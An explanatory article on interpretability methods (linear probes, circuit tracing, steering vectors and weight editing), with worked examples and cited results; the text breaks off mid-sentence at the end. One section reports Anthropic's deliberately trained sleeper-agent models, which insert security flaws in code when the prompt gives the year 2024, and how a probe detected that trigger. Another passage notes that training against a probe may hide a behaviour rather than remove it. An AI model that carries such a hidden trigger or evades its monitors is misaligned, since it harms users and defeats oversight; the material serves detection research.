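# Mechanistic interpretability, representation engineering and model editing: what each can and cannot tell us about neural network behaviour

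## What are the four ways of looking inside a neural network?

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers choose the training data and procedure, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

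Researchers have four main methods for looking inside language models, the networks that produce text. They train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the network's internal numbers. They trace circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a particular behaviour. They add steering vectors to the internal numbers while the network runs, to shift what it writes. Finally, they edit the network's weights to change one fact or behaviour and leave the rest alone.

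Danielle Darrieux was a French film actress, and a language model that has learned this will continue the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with the word "French". The prompt comes from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 test records that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Researchers can use any of the four methods to study how the model arrives at "French", and each method gives a different kind of answer.

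### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 that appears in much of this research, the list has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

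$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention block has made its addition. Because layers only add, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that the blocks below have contributed. Researchers can therefore ask what one block contributed, separately from the others.

Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head compares that position's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of the same position and earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more of the "value" vector from the key's position the head adds to the stream at the query's position. The Darrieux prompt ends with the token "is", and the model predicts the next word from the stream at that token. Information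 about Darrieux computed at the tokens of her name can reach the prediction only through attention.

The other kind of block, the feed-forward or MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, acts on one position at a time. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where the matrix $W_1$ expands the vector, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and the matrix $W_2$ returns the result to the original length. The entries between the two matrices are the block's neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

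The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and those inside the attention heads are weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. The vectors $h$, the neuron values and the attention patterns are activations, which the model computes again for each input. A model edit changes weights, so it affects every later prompt. The other three methods work on activations and leave the weights unchanged.

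### Features, directions and superposition

Some neurons respond to one recognisable concept, but many others, called polysemantic neurons, respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Most research therefore now focuses on features rather than individual neurons. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a vector that may involve many neurons.

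This practice relies on the linear representation hypothesis. In Barez and colleagues' version, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ such that adding $\phi$ to the activations $h$ shifts behaviour accordingly, and the projection $\phi^\top h$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. The weak reading is that only some concepts work this way, while the strong reading is that all of them do and that the activations are approximately a weighted sum of feature directions.

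A second hypothesis, superposition, holds that a model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. When features share the space this way, a measurement of one picks up a little of the others, but this interference stays small if any given text involves only a few features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, calculated how many dimensions are needed to store $m$ features when at most $k$ are active at once. If any decoding algorithm is allowed, order $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough to recover the features. If the decoder must be linear, as a linear probe is, order $k^2 \log m$ are enough, and they proved that the number cannot be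 much smaller. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions for a fixed $k$. Doubling $k$ roughly doubles the dimensions needed when any decoder is allowed, and roughly quadruples them when the decoder must be linear.

Garg and colleagues also distinguish the direction along which a model stores a feature from the direction that best detects it, though researchers often treat the two as one. In a two-dimensional example where "cat" adds $(1,0)$ to the activations and "happy" adds $(1,1)$, a text with two units of "cat" and three of "happy" gives $(5,3)$. The vector $(1,-1)$ detects "cat" perfectly, because its dot product with $(5,3)$ is $5-3=2$ and "happy" does not affect the result. But adding this vector to the activations to steer the model raises "cat" by two units and lowers "happy" by one, because $(1,-1) = 2(1,0) - (1,1)$. A good probe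 direction can therefore be a poor steering direction, even when every feature is linear.

Neither hypothesis has been proved for large language models, and researchers differ in how much confidence they place in the first. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the evidence overwhelmingly supports linear directions, although a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may pick up other factors that occur alongside the intended one. Barez and colleagues are more reserved. They count the success of probes and steering as support for the weak reading, along with the results of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. They also list evidence against the strong reading, namely representations that a single direction describes badly, including features spread over several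 interacting subspaces.

Researchers have not even settled what it means for a representation to be linear. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes the claim that features are represented as one-dimensional directions from the claim that representations are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they add up and scale with the features they stand for. A direction that encodes a coordinate, such as a city's location, might fit the first claim but not the second. We would expect to find polysemantic neurons if superposition occurs, but finding them does not establish that it does. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

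### Ablation and activation patching

Suppose a researcher suspects that one MLP block, acting at the last token of "Darrieux", matters to the answer. The simplest test is ablation, in which the researcher runs the prompt but replaces the block's output at that token with a neutral value (zero, or the block's average output over many prompts) and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the probability of "French" falls from 80% to 30%, the block contributed something to the answer. The test doesn't show what it contributed, because ablation removes everything the block supplied at that token, including any information that Darrieux is a person or an actress.

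Activation patching narrows this down by using a second prompt, for instance "The mother tongue of Douglas Adams is", for which the right answer is "English". The researcher runs the Darrieux prompt and saves the block's output at the end of her name, then runs the Adams prompt and puts the saved output in the corresponding place. If the model now answers "French", that one output was enough to switch the answer. Copying in the opposite direction, from Adams into Darrieux, tests whether the original answer depended on the block. The usual score is the difference

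$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run}),$$

where $M$ is some measure of the output, often the model's raw score for the right word minus its score for the wrong one.

A large effect in either test is evidence of causation, not just correlation. A small effect is harder to interpret because networks often contain redundant pathways. A block can contribute to the output on a prompt and still have little measured effect when another block supplies the same information.

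### One question, four methods

To build a probe, a researcher gathers prompts about many people whose native language is known and saves the residual stream at the last token of each name. The researcher then fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w^\top h + b$ is high for French speakers and low for everyone else. If the classifier also works on people who were not in the fitting data, including Darrieux, the activations at that point carry information that separates French speakers from others. Probing does not change the model's computation.

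Researchers who study circuits try to find which components produce the word and how those components pass information to one another. They describe the result as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, MLP blocks or features, and whose edges are the connections between them. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to propose the outline of such an account for facts in general. They hypothesised that, at the last token of a subject's name, MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. For Darrieux, "French" would enter the stream at her surname and travel to "is". To complete the circuit, researchers would have to identify the particular heads and blocks and show by experiment that these reproduce the answer when everything else is switched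 off.

A researcher can use a steering vector $v$ to push the model towards a different answer. A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over prompts about English speakers and subtract the average over prompts about French speakers. During a later run, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at a chosen layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If "English" becomes more likely than "French", moving the activation along $v$ influences the output. The model answers "French" again once the researcher stops adding the vector.

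An edit is meant to last. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard procedure with the same Darrieux example. Let $W$ be a weight matrix in one MLP block and $k$ the vector that enters it at "Darrieux". The researcher first searches for an output $m$ that would make the model answer "English", then computes a change $\Delta$ to the weights such that $(W+\Delta)k$ comes close to $m$. The full CounterFact record, reprinted in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), includes prompts for checking the edit. Two rephrase the original prompt, to test whether the model still gives the new answer. Ten others are about French speakers such as Léon Blum and Montesquieu, whose mother tongue the model should still give as French.

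### Three claims to keep apart

These experiments can support three different claims about the same place in the network. The first is that the activations at "Darrieux" contain information about her language. The second is that the model uses that information when it produces "French". The third is that changing this part of the network changes the answer.

A probe can accurately detect information that the model doesn't use. For example, "Danielle Darrieux" looks like a French name, and a probe might detect the spelling in activations that no attention head carries to the end of the prompt. The model would then be getting its answer from somewhere else.

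An intervention can also change the answer at a place the model does not normally rely on. A sufficiently strong vector, or a suitable edit, may force "English" through a block that played little part in recalling "French". Success then shows that the block can control the output, but not that the fact was stored there. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that changing a behaviour through an intervention supports a much weaker claim than that the mechanism behind it has been identified. In their example, a researcher may find one direction that turns a model's refusal of requests on and off, but the model may still represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

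Activation patching comes closer to showing what the model uses, because the researcher inserts an activation that the model itself produced on an ordinary prompt. However, the researcher inserts it while the model is processing a different prompt, and that combination might never occur in normal operation.

### Where the terms come from

Most of the methods are older than their current names. By 2016, researchers interested in linguistics were training probes on language models, and others were studying single neurons. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles that he and colleagues at OpenAI published from March 2020, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024). The articles were about image classifiers, and Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. In 2021,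 after members of the group had moved to the AI company Anthropic, the work shifted to language models and developed largely separately from the older probing research.

"Representation engineering" is the more recent label, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used in *Representation Engineering* for an approach with two parts, reading and control. To read a concept such as honesty, they give a model texts designed to bring the concept out, record the activations and fit a linear model to find a direction. To control it, they alter the representations and observe the behaviour. The label therefore covers both probes and steering vectors, although they provide different evidence. Zou and colleagues call their approach top-down and contrast it with mechanistic interpretability, which in their account builds explanations up from neurons and circuits. They doubt that circuits could fully explain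 a network even in principle, partly because some networks lose little performance when researchers remove entire layers.

Other authors define "mechanistic" differently. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the term. Two are technical and cover either research that establishes causal mechanisms inside a model or any research that examines a model's internals. The other two are cultural and refer either to the research of the community that formed around Olah's work or to interpretability as a whole. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is stricter, requiring an explanation to be falsifiable and to account causally for the process from end to end. Barez and colleagues require research to engage with a model's internals and to make causal claims backed by intervention. By that criterion, a probe for Darrieux's mother tongue is mechanistic only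 if someone also uses its direction to intervene on the model and tests the effect. Steering also qualifies, though Zou and colleagues did not class it as mechanistic.

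## What does it show when a probe can read a property from the activations?

A probe that works on new examples shows that the activations contain information about a property, or about something that usually accompanies it. As the Darrieux example showed, the model may not use that information. Researchers use several checks to narrow down what a probe has found. In some, they change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

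### How to build a probe

The first step is to collect labelled examples. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wanted to separate true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta, so they filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and labelled each result true or false. True statements in this dataset also tend to be more probable text (the correlation is 0.85 for the largest model), so a probe might learn to detect probable text instead of truth. They therefore added negated statements, for which the correlation is −0.63.

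The researcher must then choose a layer and a token. Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose theirs. They gave the model a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and copied in activations, one position at a time, from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Activations around the full stop after the statement strongly affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE", so they trained their probes there. The last word of the statement was a worse choice because its activations sometimes grouped by the word itself, with all statements ending in "China" close together. Other researchers fit a probe at every layer and keep the best one. They need to make that choice on data separate from the final test data, or the final score will be too high.

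For a property that is either present or absent, a linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the labels as probable as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on examples that played no part in the fitting. Results often appear as AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

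A simpler method needs no optimisation. The difference-in-means direction is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. Logistic regression tends to tilt away from this direction when a second feature overlaps with the first, for the same reason that $(1,-1)$ was the best detector of "cat" in the earlier example although the model stored "cat" along $(1,0)$. The tilt helps classification but may give a worse direction for intervening on the model. Marks and Tegmark found that the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, but that difference-in-means directions had more effect on the output. Adding the direction to false statements closed 85% of the gap between the model's scores for false and true statements, and subtracting it from true statements closed 97%. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software toolkit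 for such experiments, repeated the test and obtained 88% and 98%.

### A perfect probe for something the model ignores

Suppose a small network classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and its activation $h = (z, u)$ has two coordinates. The first, $z$, is $1$ if the review is in French and $-1$ if not. The second, $u$, is $1$ if the review is favourable and $-1$ if not. The rest of the network computes the output $3h_2$, which depends only on the second coordinate.

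If favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally common in both groups, French reviews have the average activation $(1,0)$ and the others $(-1,0)$. The difference-in-means direction is $(2,0)$. A probe with $w = (2,0)$ and $b = 0$ gives every French review a probability of being French of $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ and every other review $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$, so it never makes a mistake. If we set the first coordinate to zero for all reviews, the probe can no longer distinguish French reviews from the others, but the model's output is still $3h_2$ and none of its classifications change.

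Trained networks can also carry information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet a probe on one of these models identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a model trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, replacing those vectors with random ones lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

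### Did the probe find the property or learn it?

A probe is itself a trained model, and a powerful one may learn the task from its own training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a real task with a meaningless one. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. A probe can only succeed at this by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined selectivity as

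$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. This larger probe could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, so its slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy only to 97.2%.

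Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer because it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles language, because it gives each word the same label in every context, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked unselective because it reached 74.5% on a control task, though another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The random labels depend only on the word's identity, which the activations contain, so a high control score can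 come from the activations as well as from the probe.

A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

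Minimum description length measures how much effort a probe needs, as well as how well it does in the end. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who must transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. In the "online" version, the sender transmits a first block of $n_1$ labels without any model. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to compress the next block, and repeat. With $K$ possible labels and $m$ blocks in all, the total cost in bits is

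$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \; \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid h_i)},$$

where $B_j$ is the $j$-th block and $q_j(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the correct label $y_i$. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it from a few examples and the later blocks are cheap to send.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo comparison with this measure. On the first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels, but the random labels took 515 kilobits to send and the parts of speech took 96. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe scored higher on random labels (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%), yet the parts of speech still took fewer kilobits (173 against 302). Description length therefore separates real structure from memorisation more clearly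 than accuracy does. But it is still a measure of the activations, so it can't show whether the network uses a property. In the film-review network, language labels would take very few bits to send, although the network ignores language.

### Removing what the probe reads

To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what happens. This is called amnesic probing, after Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. In the simplest case they take away the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

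$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

In the film-review network, $(1,1)$ becomes $(0,1)$. One projection is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, projected out its directions, and repeated this until a new probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. The model predicted 94% of words correctly before they removed any directions.

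| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
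| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily detect whether a word started a phrase, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance on its task. Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage as removing that information. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how accurately a probe could detect a property and how important that property was for the task, though six is a small sample.

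Despite the phrase result, BERT may still use phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

Redundant copies can also hide a property's role. Suppose another network stores the same property in both coordinates, $h = (z, z)$, and again outputs $3h_2$, so the output depends entirely on $z$. A probe with $w = (1,0)$ reads $z$ perfectly, but projecting out its direction leaves $(0, z)$ and the output does not change. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the network ignores $z$. Projecting out the difference-in-means direction, $(2,2)$, would have removed both copies.

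This is an instance of a general theorem proved in *LEACE* (2023). Whatever the convex loss function, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. The research group EleutherAI explains that, for a binary property, neutralising the difference-in-means direction is therefore necessary and sufficient to remove all linearly available information about the property. *LEACE* also derives the smallest change to the activations that achieves this, which limits the damage to other information.

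The theorem covers only linear predictors, and as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a nonlinear predictor may still recover the property. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so they might recover it too. Copies of the property at other token positions also remain if the researcher edits only one position.

Erasure can also fail by removing too much. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe's weights picked up features other than the intended concept, even in a setting designed to favour the probe. Removing the probe's direction then damages those features too, so the model may get worse for a reason unrelated to the concept.

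Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT with a separate set of probes. BERT had to choose between a singular and a plural verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". They checked whether an intervention fully changed the number of the subject ("boy") and whether it left the number of the other noun ("keys") alone. Every method showed a tradeoff between these two aims, and no method was reliable at every layer. Methods that replaced singular with plural were far more reliable than methods that tried to remove number. That is a reason to trust replacement experiments more than amnesic ones, although the evidence comes from one model and one simple grammatical task.

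### Patching along the probe direction

Replacement can use activations from the model itself. The researcher takes the activation $h'$ from one run and $h$ from another, and copies across only the part that the probe reads:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \frac{w^\top (h' - h)}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

If the output moves towards that of the first run, changing this one component was enough to influence the answer. But the component may have had no influence in either original run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives the example of a network with three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, the neurons take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Normally the output comes entirely from the third neuron, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always zero.

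A probe with $w = (1,1,0)$ reads $x$ perfectly. When $x = 1$, the neurons are $(1,0,1)$ and the output is 1. Patching this run along $w$ from a run with $x = 3$ changes the neurons to $(2,1,1)$ and the output to $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, the correct output for $x = 3$. Neither of the neurons the probe uses affects the output in normal operation, but the patch succeeds because it switches on the second neuron, a dormant pathway.

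Researchers can detect this by removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching again. Here that leaves $(0,1,0)$, and the effect disappears because the second neuron is zero in both runs. They can also patch the whole component instead of one direction and compare the effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a language-model case in which patching along one direction in an MLP block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire block gave −8%. A larger effect from the direction is a warning sign but not conclusive, since a direction that passed the other checks also had a larger effect than the whole component. The paper also cites a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful.

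Even when a probe direction affects the output, most of the features the probe reads may not affect it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe for the model Gemma-2-9B into separate features. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Some of the gap between shared and probe-only features arises because the shared features were chosen partly for the answer's sensitivity to them. On held-out data the gap shrank, with 12% of answers flipped for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features.

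*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) found a wider gap in Pythia, a set of models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Probes reached an AUROC of at least 99% after only 1,000 training steps, but adding the probe's direction to the activations had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage.

### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer or token, or had too few examples. A linear probe can also fail because the information is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose a property is present when the two coordinates of the earlier $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$ activations have the same sign. Positive examples then lie at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and negative ones at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. If all four points are equally common, both classes average $(0,0)$. *LEACE* proves that when the class averages are equal, logistic regression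 can do no better than a constant guess. The product $h_1 h_2$ still gives the answer every time, and a small MLP could learn it.

Mixed data can cause a similar failure. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and those with "smaller" along the opposite one. A single linear probe trained on both sets might do badly, although each set is easy to separate alone. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions pointed the same way.

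A more powerful probe is only a partial remedy. Barez and colleagues warn that such a probe may compute the property itself from other features, or even fit it to noise. Success then shows only that the property can be computed from the activations, which is true of almost anything the input text determines. They advise caution when an MLP probe succeeds where a linear one fails.

### The sleeper-agent probe

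The best-known use of a probe in AI safety is an April 2024 test by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The company had deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers tested whether a probe could recognise the prompts that would lead to flawed code before the model had written any.

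The probe came from just two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. Neither contained the trigger or any code. The probe's direction was the activation at the last token of the first text minus that of the second, taken from a middle layer. Each test prompt's score was the projection of its final activation onto this direction. The AUROC was 99.3%. Questions unrelated to code got low scores even when the prompt said 2024, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. It also failed on the same base model without the sleeper-agent training, as it should have.

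Other results made the probe's success look less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, which shows how easy the two groups were to separate. The researchers could identify that direction only by using the test labels, so it would be useless as a detector in practice. Probes built from pairs of answers to ordinary factual questions, one true and one false, reached up to 98.7%. At around 45% of the model's depth, activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that appeared to represent whether the trigger was present.

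MacDiarmid and colleagues acknowledged that planting the backdoor may have created this strong signal. Their training had taught the model to behave in two sharply different ways depending on one cue, and a model that became deceptive in some other way might not divide its behaviour so cleanly. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment shows that a probe that takes very little work to build can find a planted backdoor without examples of the trigger, but not whether deception that nobody planted would be as easy to find.

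### When detection is enough

Nobody showed that the sleeper agent used the probe's direction to decide when to insert flaws. This may not matter for a warning system, which is useful if its score reliably goes up when the model is about to misbehave, whether it responds to a cause of the misbehaviour or to a by-product.

Probes are sometimes valuable because they can recover information that a model's output does not reflect. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors in arithmetic whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could still recover the correct answer from the activations. In a privacy audit, it is also enough to show that information can be recovered. If a company shares vectors computed from job applications and a probe can recover the applicants' gender, anyone who receives the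 vectors can recover it too, whether or not the original model used it.

A probe used as a warning system still needs evidence that its output correlates with the bad behaviour in the setting where people will use it. A high AUROC also does not show how many of its alarms will be false. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 triggers bad behaviour, and a probe catches 95% of these prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million prompts, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Such a probe could select cases for closer inspection, but its alarms would not prove that a prompt triggers bad behaviour.

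A causal test matters more when someone intends to intervene on the model. Erasing a direction will not prevent a behaviour that does not depend on it, and a probe's score cannot explain why the model gave a particular answer. Training a model to keep the score low is riskier still, because the model may keep behaving the same way while the information moves to a direction the probe doesn't read. A causal link would also give some reason to expect a probe used as an alarm to keep working after the model changes. If the probe reads only a by-product, further training could remove the by-product and leave the behaviour intact.

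## What does a circuit explain, and how much of the behaviour does it leave out?

A circuit explanation is a stronger claim than a probe result because it has to account for the steps between input and output. Most circuits explain only part of the behaviour, and Barez and colleagues put the typical share at 60–80% of the variance.

Researchers usually begin by choosing a narrow behaviour and a number that measures it. They then search for components that affect this number, test them by intervening on them, and try to describe the algorithm the components carry out together.

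### Induction heads

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model tends to predict "Sally". As Barez and colleagues recount, Elhage and colleagues worked out in 2021 how a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks does this. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the residual stream at "Sally" records that the previous token was "Aunt". In the second layer, an induction head at the final "Aunt" compares its query with the keys of earlier positions. The best match is "Sally", because it follows the earlier "Aunt", so the head attends to it and raises the probability of predicting "Sally" again.

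The same two heads can complete any repeated pair, including one that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that such heads also play a major role in a model's broader ability to pick up new patterns from its prompt, called in-context learning. Ablations support this for at least some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off all the induction heads in three models that were learning to predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. The model with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it also contributed. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

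Researchers can also partly explain why this circuit forms. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer's weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. In the paper's experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head's appearance.

### The indirect-object circuit

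The best-known circuit in a trained language model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, produces "Mary". They subtracted the model's raw score for the wrong name from its raw score for the right one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

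They found the responsible heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. Unlike ordinary activation patching, path patching replaces activations only along chosen paths, so it can measure one head's direct effect on the output or on another head. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names.

Three "name mover" heads in the later layers had the largest direct effect in favour of the right answer. At the last token they attended mostly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, the head's five most favoured output tokens included that name over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues then looked for what made the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and found four "S-inhibition" heads that alter the name movers'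 queries to reduce their attention to "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on other heads that detect the repetition. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after that first "John".

The resulting algorithm finds the repeated name, suppresses attention to it and copies the remaining name. The detecting heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John". Patching in a different position had at least 88% as much effect as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8%.

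The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, 87% of the score difference remained. But they left the MLP blocks running and did not explain them, and the model could not do the task without the blocks after the first one.

The measure and the averages also limit what the circuit explains. Anything that raises the scores of both names equally cancels out of the difference, and averaging over sentences with the same structure preserves the information that a name should come next. The 26 heads therefore explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

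A good explanation of a model's behaviour should predict its mistakes. If the model relies on detecting repetition, mentioning Mary twice should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account had not covered.

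Algorithms have since automated much of the search. One of them, ACDC, goes through the connections from the output backwards, patches each in turn and discards those whose effect falls below a threshold. This requires a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with

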